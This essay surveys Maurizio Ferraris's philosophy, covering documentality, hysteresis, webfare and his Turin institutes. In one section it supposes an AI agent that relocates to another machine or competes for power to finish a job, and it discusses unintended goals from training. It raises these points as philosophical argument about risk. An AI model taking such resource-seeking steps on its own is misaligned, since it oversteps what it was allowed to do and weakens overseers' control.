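In an exchange with Searle named after the book, *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle 2003), the British philosopher Barry Smith found a deeper difficulty. He grants that the formula suits banknotes, which are paper, and presidents, who are people, but he can find no X for a debt. An IOU only records a debt, and many debts involve no paper. Searle replied that Smith had misread him. He meant the formula as a reminder that institutional facts hold only because people treat things as having a certain status, not as an account of what "social objects" are.

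Ferraris thinks the missing X is the record. Even money in a bank's computer, which may look immaterial, needs a lot of plastic and silicon, as a dump full of old machines shows. He adds that without some physical trace, nobody could tell a hundred real thalers from a hundred imaginary ones.

Smith had already argued against this neat solution. He denied that erasing the traces in people's brains would erase the debt. He also describes a Dutch painting that turns up in a family's cellar in Genoa, ninety years after a meeting in Amsterdam. A ten-year investigation shows that it belongs to the family. Smith argues that it must therefore have belonged to them during those ninety years too, when no document supported their claim. Ferraris could fairly answer that the investigators must have found traces of some kind, or they would have had nothing to investigate.

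The equals sign in "object = inscribed act" is harder to defend. Taken literally, it implies that the US Constitution is some ink on parchment. In a footnote to the 2006 article, Ferraris considers a weaker version, in which a social object depends on having some record but not on any particular one, just as a game of chess can be played with a board, a computer or two good memories. This seems much better, because it means Anna can photocopy Bruno's note without doubling his debt.

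Ferraris's attack on collective intentionality is uneven. He is good on Searle's examples of the orchestra and the football team. Orchestra players have a score and a conductor, and the conductor would be useless if the players really shared one intention. He is also right that society involves a great deal of conflict, which talk of "we accept" tends to hide. His argument from inflation is weaker. He says that if shared belief gave money its value, printing more of it ought to make people richer, when in fact it makes them poorer. But Searle was explaining why a note is money, not how much it buys. The argument would also count against Ferraris's own appeal to documents, since a thousand-mark note became worthless without any change in what was printed on it.

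### Who accepts the documents?

The main objection to documentality is that a record obliges nobody unless people accept it. Bruno's note matters because he, Anna and ultimately a court treat such notes as binding. Even Casetta and Torrengo (2014), who favour the theory, say that documents in turn depend on people's shared acceptance of the procedures that produce them. Similarly, Giovagnoli (2012) calls Ferraris's account partial because it doesn't cover intentions and communication fully enough.

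The most thorough critic is Richard Davies, who translated *Documentalità* into English. *What Documents Cannot Do* (Davies 2014) starts with the example of a marriage, which Ferraris explains by the register the couple signed. The register is valid because the registrar had authority, and that authority comes from another document, which is valid because some institution had the power to issue it. Ferraris needs this series to end in a document, but Davies thinks it ends in a social fact. He points out that many societies without writing have had marriages, some form of money, and boundaries that outsiders may not cross freely.

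Ferraris can answer that these societies kept their records in memory. Davies anticipates this answer and objects that the great merit of documents was that more than one person could check them, which they can't do with a trace in somebody's brain. He would find it contorted if Ferraris told him that their lunch appointment consisted of a document inscribed on both their brains.

Davies also brings up the Donation of Constantine, a document in which the emperor supposedly gave the pope power over the Western Empire. It was in circulation by the late eighth century, entered canon law and convinced nearly everyone for five or six hundred years, until Lorenzo Valla exposed it as a forgery in 1440. The document looked entirely valid, but Constantine had given nothing away. Ferraris could reply that his rule requires an act and that there had been none, but then the donation would depend on the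 act rather than the document. The example is also awkward for Searle, because people accepted the donation for centuries.

Ferraris's best reply to the objection about acceptance is in his interview with Gratton. He argues that people never met and agreed that money would buy things. We are born into a world of laws and paperwork older than we are, and we obey them with little idea of how they work. Agreement comes later, if at all, when some people decide that a rule is unfair and try to win others over.

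This surely describes most people's lives correctly. Bruno, for example, never chose the law of contract. But it explains how people come to accept documents, which implies that documents need to be accepted. A 10,000-lira note carries the same ink today as it did in 2001, but no shop will take it. Ferraris would say that a law withdrew the lira, but that law is also a document, so Davies can ask his question about it too.

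By 2018 Ferraris was making a bolder claim, that documents are also sufficient for social reality, provided that beings like us, with senses and memory, exist. This condition makes the claim safer but much less bold, since Searle would hardly deny that people and documents together are enough to make a society.

### The web as a recording machine

Despite its problems as a definition, the theory prepared Ferraris well for the web. If society rests on records, a machine that records nearly everything ought to change society a great deal. He calls this change the documedia revolution, from "document" and "media". Unlike an old television set, a phone records its user's reactions to what it shows, and even the most trivial of these can turn out to have value.

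*Documanità* (2021; in English *Doc-Humanity*, 2022) places the web in a history that starts with the first tools. In *Isteresi ed esteriorizzazione dell'umano*, an interview about the book, Fossati Levi (2023) asked Ferraris how he had moved from texts to documents, then to traces, and now to hysteresis. Ferraris answered that he had kept asking what was essential. The term "hysteresis" comes from physics, where it describes how iron stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. Ferraris uses it for any effect that outlasts its cause. For example, an ape may knock down fruit with a stick and leave the stick under the tree, but a human who has cleaned and shaped a stick takes it along, so the effect of that work persists in the tool.

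Ferraris finds four elements in hysteresis. The first is recording, and amnesia shows how much depends on it. The second is repetition, which he thinks gives us ideas, since a word has a meaning we can share only because we can use it again. The third is alteration, in which many records together yield something that no single one contained. For example, the position of one phone means little, but many phones in one field probably mean a concert. The fourth is interruption. Everything ends, and living things feel the pressure of this in advance.

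A principle that covers magnets, sticks and concerts is too wide to distinguish a contract from a scar, but it helps Ferraris explain what is new about the web. Tools have always stored past work, but a hammer still needs someone's strength and aim, whereas the web only needs people to go on living their lives while it records them. Its builders were after other things, such as selling advertising space, and discovered the value of the data along the way. Webfare, Ferraris's proposal for sharing that value, starts from this point.

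Ferraris therefore disagrees with the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who thinks that digital life is making the world less real. Ferraris notes that devices have moved closer to the body, from the desk to the lap, the pocket and the wrist, because bodies are what they have to record. He also argues that people in the metaverse would still need real food, since a virtual turkey can't feed them, and that Han must be eating real food too, since he is still writing books.

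### Why a computer does not mind a flat battery

Ferraris's view of AI follows from this picture of a machine that depends on living people. He doesn't defend human intelligence as special. Ferraris (2019), in *Responsività*, places humans halfway between animals and automata and regards intelligence as the automatic part. In this sense, computers and abacuses think too. When a supermarket scanner fails to read a barcode, the cashier types in the number printed under it. Ferraris denies that the cashier has understood the price any better than the scanner does when it works. Similarly, a person who says that six times eight is forty-eight is reciting a rhyme learned at school.

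The cashier differs from the scanner in having a body, and the argument about AI rests on that difference. It goes roughly as follows:

1. An organism has a metabolism, which it must keep supplied, and when it stops it stops for good.
2. It therefore has needs.
3. Needs give it ends, and with them a future. Ferraris's example is the question of where to have dinner tonight.
4. A machine has no metabolism and no needs, so its only ends are the ones people built it to serve.
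5. It therefore doesn't want anything.

Ferraris told Fossati Levi that a computer with a flat battery does not feel ill, suffer or fight another computer for its battery. It switches off and does not care. In *Archeologia dello spirito*, Ferraris (2023) makes the same contrast between a thermostat, which has no intention of regulating the temperature, and a young mammal, which wants its mother's milk.

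Human beings are a more complicated case because they meet their needs with tools and institutions. A pen is for writing, and a university is for granting degrees, among other things. Once these exist, people can have ends that their bodies alone could not have produced, such as becoming an associate professor, which Rousseau's natural man could never have wanted.

Ferraris (2025), in *La pelle* ("The Skin"), sums this up in the image of the skin, where an organism meets the world and can be hurt by it. Computers do not live, die, fear, get bored or, above all, want anything. Fedriga (2025), in *Salvare la pelle*, an admiring review, stresses that a body's death is permanent, whereas someone can always turn a machine back on. Ferraris had earlier questioned whether the replicant's death in *Blade Runner* was permanent, since a decent repair might have revived it the following year.

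### Agents that pursue goals

The fourth step seemed easier to defend when computers mostly waited for the next instruction. In 2026 people give AI agents a goal and let them work unsupervised for hours. An agent working on software adopts many smaller goals that nobody gave it as it divides up the job, writes and runs code, finds out why the code failed and tries another way.

Such an agent might be running on a laptop with a low battery. If it can read the battery level and has three hours of work left, it has a reason to save its files, ask someone for a charger or move to another machine, whether or not it suffers. It might even compete with other programs for power, for the sake of the job rather than its own.

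Ferraris can reply that the agent's smaller goals all derive from the one its user typed in, so it differs from a thermostat only in taking more steps. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, and it faces two difficulties. First, developers do not specify everything a modern AI system will aim at. They train it and then see how it behaves, and training can leave it pursuing a goal that nobody intended. It is odd to call that a goal people gave it. Second, Ferraris himself insists that evolution had no purpose when it produced creatures with purposes, so he cannot rule out on principle that training might do something similar.

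The other difficulty comes from Ferraris's own account of human ends. A student's wish for a degree is hers, although a university put it within her reach. If people can get an end from outside and make it their own, then an outside origin is not enough to show that a machine's ends are not its own. Ferraris has to appeal to the body instead, and say that failure can hurt the student but not the machine. That may well be true, and the lack of a metabolism is a plausible reason for thinking that nothing matters to a machine. But it is a poor reason for thinking that a machine pursues no goals, because a system can steer towards a goal very effectively without caring whether it gets there.

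This difference matters when assessing danger. According to the publisher's summary of *La pelle*, computers want nothing, and "Once we know this, the fear disappears." But this should remove only the fear that computers have desires of their own. A virus has no metabolism of its own and wants nothing, yet Ferraris remarks in the interview that viruses have never been so powerful. What an AI agent does to a company's files or a power grid depends on the goal it pursues and how capable it is, wherever that goal came from. People can also deliberately give it bad goals.

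Ferraris partly allows for this. He says that the ethics of AI is meant to enlighten the people who program the machines, not to improve the machines' morals, which implies that there is something to be careful about. This is sound advice as long as the programmers can tell what their systems will pursue. Russo (2025), who discusses the book from a design perspective in the essay *Pensare con la pelle*, also rejects alarm about machines taking over and worries more about how the accumulation of technology affects the environment and people. Fedriga thinks it senseless to fear that machines will become human, but a machine does not have to become human to do harm. If Ferraris is right, no machine will hurt people because it is afraid to die, but one could still hurt them while finishing a job.

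## What has he built and written outside his books?

Ferraris thinks the ethics of AI should enlighten the people who program the machines. That requires philosophers and engineers to work together, and he has spent much of his career setting up places in Turin where they can. The first, Labont, began among philosophers twenty years before the second.

### Labont and the *Rivista di Estetica*

Ferraris founded Labont, short for "laboratory for ontology", in 1999 with Tiziana Andina and Carola Barbero, according to Labont (2023), the centre's record of its first twenty-four years. Andina (2015), in *Essere Maurizio Ferraris*, gives him the credit. She says he started from an intuition, and admits that she can't tell how clear it was at the time. In her view Italian universities had lost their bearings and were making their humanities courses more like secondary school. Ferraris analysed the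 problem in *Una Ikea di università* (2001), and she calls Labont his constructive answer. (The answer came two years before the book, so he may have worked out the diagnosis as he went along.)

He also wanted to bring together two kinds of philosopher who seldom read each other. Analytic philosophers, the majority in English-speaking countries, value clear definitions and step-by-step argument. Continental philosophers, mostly trained on French and German authors, are better at asking which questions need attention in their own time. Andina finds both strengths in Ferraris. At Labont the two groups could work together on ontology, since someone trained on Derrida, someone trained on logic and a lawyer can all ask what a contract or a work of art is. Labont's *About* lists the departments of law, psychology and management among those taking part.

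The centre's guests and prizewinners reflect this mixture. Its Paolo Bozzi Prize went first to Barry Smith, the critic of Searle, and then to Achille Varzi, an analytic metaphysician at Columbia. Later winners included Markus Gabriel and Graham Harman, allies in the realist cause. The centre also invited opponents such as Massimo Cacciari, who held its Jacques Derrida chair in 2016, a year after he had told the new realists that there is no subject and no object.

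By 2023 Labont had more than sixty members and had organised about eighty international conferences. Elena Casetta, Giuliano Torrengo and Davide Dal Sasso, who have all written about Ferraris's philosophy, worked there before they got university posts. This is a credit to the centre, but it also means some of the most favourable writing on documentality comes from people close to its inventor.

Documentality, Ferraris's theory that society rests on signed documents, has been the centre's most productive idea. The Italian education ministry funded projects on it from 2006 to 2012, and the notaries' foundation paid for another in 2016 and 2017. Labont's architects apply the theory to buildings by studying a design as a series of documents that have effects in the world, leaving aside the theories of architecture behind it. In 2026 Labont listed Ferraris as president and Andina as director.

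Labont also runs the *Rivista di Estetica*, a journal of aesthetics and general philosophy that dates from 1960 and that Ferraris directs. Italy's research evaluation agency puts it in its top class, so articles in it help younger scholars qualify for chairs. Andina's essay on Ferraris appeared there. In 2021 Ferraris edited an issue on Umberto Eco with Dal Sasso and Ugo Volli, according to the catalogue of the journal's publisher, Rosenberg & Sellier.

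### Scienza Nuova

Eco, the novelist and semiotician who died in 2016, also gave his name to Ferraris's second institution. On 9 January 2019 the rectors of the University of Turin and the Polytechnic, the city's separate university for engineers and architects, signed the agreement for Scienza Nuova, an institute of advanced studies. The institute's entry in Fundit, a French directory for researchers, gives its aims as understanding the digital revolution and training "elites" to manage the changes. The Nexa Center for Internet & Society, the Polytechnic centre that supplied half the working group, has almost the same sentence on its site, with "a selected number of scholars and operators" in place of "elites".

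The institute opened on 17 September 2019. The day's programme, Scienza Nuova's *L'umanesimo davanti a noi* (2019), lists Cacciari's main lecture on "restless humanism", followed by a presentation of the project by Ferraris, the university's deputy rector for humanities research.

In *L'animale interdisciplinare*, Ferraris (2023) says he wants to bring the two cultures together because relying on a single science to rescue us, such as medicine or economics, might leave us all healthy and poor, or ill and rich. Philosophers can help by connecting things that look unrelated, a skill for which he borrows Eco's word *tuttologia*, the study of everything. He also thinks that people who fear a new technology tend to treat the previous one as natural, and he imagines a parent telling a child to stop staring at the phone and watch some television.

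His title at Scienza Nuova differs between biographies. The European Graduate School calls him director of Scienza Nuova, as does *Keynote Speakers*, an ESCL 2020 conference page whose biography of him dates from about 2021. But in 2023 Labont listed him as president and Laura Montanaro of the Polytechnic as director, and the University of Turin still called him president in May 2025. "President" is therefore right for recent years, though he may have been director before that.

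On 20 September 2023 the two universities renewed the agreement. All the Polytechnic's departments and twelve of the University's take part, according to Politecnico di Torino's press release *Rinnovata la convenzione istitutiva* (2023). Much of the institute's public work consists of talks. One series, run with the Polytechnic, asks how technology has affected each of the seven deadly sins, and the talk on sloth took place in November 2025. The press release also mentions a more ambitious aim, which is the idea behind webfare. The institute wants to find a use for data that is an alternative to what the commercial platforms do with it, but also complementary.

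### How webfare would work

Webfare is Ferraris's proposal to pay for social welfare with the value of the data people produce online. Suppose a woman uses her phone to compare running shoes, watch videos about back pain and check when her bus is due. Each activity leaves a record. Her records alone are worth almost nothing, but a company with millions of such records from many people can predict what people will buy, sell advertising or train an AI system. Ferraris concludes that she and the other users helped to produce this value, although none of them meant to.

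He has not always described this activity in the same way. Università di Torino's *Che fare?* (2025), the programme for a conference on webfare held that May, calls it work and says everyone does it all day, seven days a week, including children and the unemployed. In November, in an interview excerpted on the project's website, Webfare, Ferraris told *La Stampa* that it was mainly consumption and not work. The later version is more plausible, since few people feel they are at work when they look up a bus. It also changes who can claim the money, because workers can each demand a wage, but if people produce the value just by consuming, the claim is easier to make for humanity as a whole, and the money should go to common purposes.

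In *Comunismo digitale* (2025, "Digital Communism"), Ferraris proposes to collect the data through a right that Europeans already have, to ask a platform for the data they have produced on it. The woman could request her records and donate them to a data cooperative, which pools its members' data and manages it for their common benefit. Ordinary institutions, such as hospitals and bus companies, could also contribute the records they collect while doing their main job. Computer scientists would analyse the pool and build services on it, and most of the proceeds would go to social purposes. Because the platforms would presumably keep their own copies, Ferraris can describe the plan as communism without expropriation or violence. Since people join by choice and nobody loses any property, it looks more like an ordinary cooperative than communism.

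The last step is the least defined, because "social purposes" might mean a school, a clinic or an income for people who have lost their jobs, and somebody would have to choose between them. The members of a cooperative could vote on it, but in a national scheme the government would decide.

Ferraris presents webfare as Europe's alternative to two empires, the United States and China. He says that people in the United States are free, even to starve, while a few companies keep the value of the data, and that China redistributes this value but restricts freedom.

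### What exists so far

The Italian ministry for universities and research is funding the project with €1.53 million, slightly less than the €1.61 million budget that Labont said was under negotiation in 2023. Ferraris leads it with Tania Cerquitelli, a professor of computer science at the Polytechnic. The grant is large for a philosopher, but it would cover only a small part of a data platform for a whole country. On 26 February 2026 Cerquitelli presented the data cooperative at a conference in Genoa promoted by Legacoop, an association of Italian cooperatives.

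Ferraris has promoted webfare in talks across Italy, from Turin to Catania, and in Latin America. At the Congreso Futuro in Chile he argued that South America produces enormous amounts of data and gets no benefit from it. In Lima he defended webfare as a practical initiative that needs political will and action by institutions, both of which it still lacks. Webfare's *Events and Public Engagements* dates both visits to January 2025 but places them above events from December 2025. The list otherwise runs mostly from newest to oldest, so the year may be a mistake for 2026. In November 2025 he took a Spanish edition of his webfare manifesto to the Guadalajara book fair, where Mexico's federal electoral tribunal hosted the presentation.

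There is no sign yet that webfare has paid for anyone's welfare. It has a grant, a model and a great many lectures.

### Small sums and private lives

One person's data may be worth very little. Ferraris can accept this because his proposal relies on pooled data, and Cerquitelli argues that shared data can be worth more than the sum of its parts. This is a good answer to anyone expecting individual payments, but the total might be disappointing too. Suppose, for illustration, that a pool earned 20 euros a year for each of the European Union's 450 million inhabitants, or 9 billion euros in all. That would pay for a lot of teachers, but EU countries spend trillions on social protection every year, so it would cover well under one per cent of the bill. At that level, webfare would be a useful supplement to the welfare state but could not replace much of it.

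The companies can also object that they created most of the value, since records are of little use without servers and engineers. Webfare largely avoids this objection because the companies are asked only for the data and keep their profits. But the cooperative then has to pay for its own servers and engineers, and only the money left over can go to welfare.

Privacy is a harder problem. A cooperative that combines a shop's records of what a man buys with a phone company's records of where he goes can work out much more about him than either company could alone, perhaps even his name if it has been removed. Two of Ferraris's collaborators, Jimmy Hernández Marcelo and Pauldin Lawrence, answer that engineers can build privacy into the system from the start, and that its rules can protect individual autonomy. Donation is also voluntary, which helps, but a donor's messages and photographs contain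 information about friends who did not agree to share it.

The organisers of the May 2025 conference argued instead that digital security used to mean privacy, but that the main danger has been the manipulation of public opinion since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data in political campaigns. They may be right, but a large pool of personal data would also be useful for manipulating public opinion.

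### From *Alfabeta* to the *Corriere*

Ferraris has written for the general public since before he had a university post. In 1979, the year he graduated, he joined the cultural magazine *Alfabeta*, where he was an editor and then co-director until 1988. Its committee included Eco and Pier Aldo Rovatti, who was later Vattimo's co-editor. From 1989 to 2010 Ferraris contributed to the cultural supplement of *Il Sole 24 Ore*, Italy's main business newspaper. He then moved to *la Repubblica*, which printed his announcement of new realism in 2011.

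Ferraris probably moved from *la Repubblica* to the *Corriere della Sera* in 2021 or 2022, and he was certainly writing for the *Corriere* in 2025. The biography from about 2021 still lists *la Repubblica*, along with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in Zurich and *Libération* in Paris. A later Labont profile lists only the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* and the *Corriere*.

Ferraris likes to start his newspaper columns from recent news. His *Corriere* column of 11 August 2025 opens by asking how a confederation of 450 million people, the world's third-largest economy, could find itself on its knees on a Scottish golf course before the United States and China. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission's president had agreed a trade deal with Donald Trump at his Turnberry golf resort. Ferraris's answer, according to the headline, is that the data of the web is gold and that Europe must start from there.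 The opening is a memorable introduction to a plan for data cooperatives, but it is not clear that they would have helped Europe with tariffs on cars.

Ferraris is sharper when he has an opponent, as in his column of 23 December, *Il treno nascosto dei dati* (Ferraris, 2025), which opens with the old warning in French stations that one train can hide another. He was answering an editorial in which Paolo Benanti and Sebastiano Maffettone deplored American "surveillance capitalism", the business of making money by tracking what people do. Ferraris replies that tracking people is not surveillance unless punishment or reward follows. He says the platforms want money and are not trying to establish a moral kingdom, so they leave us entirely free, even to starve to death without their stepping in. He adds that Benanti and Maffettone have forgotten that America is not the only country involved.

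The joke about starving makes a serious point about who gets the money, but Ferraris's definition of surveillance is too narrow. A man who secretly reads his neighbour's letters is spying on him even if he never acts on what he reads. The definition also raises a problem for webfare. An advertising company cannot stop anyone's pension, but a welfare office can. If that office also held the pooled data, it could watch people and then reward or punish them, which would be surveillance even by Ferraris's definition. So if webfare goes ahead, whoever holds the data should have no say over anyone's benefits.
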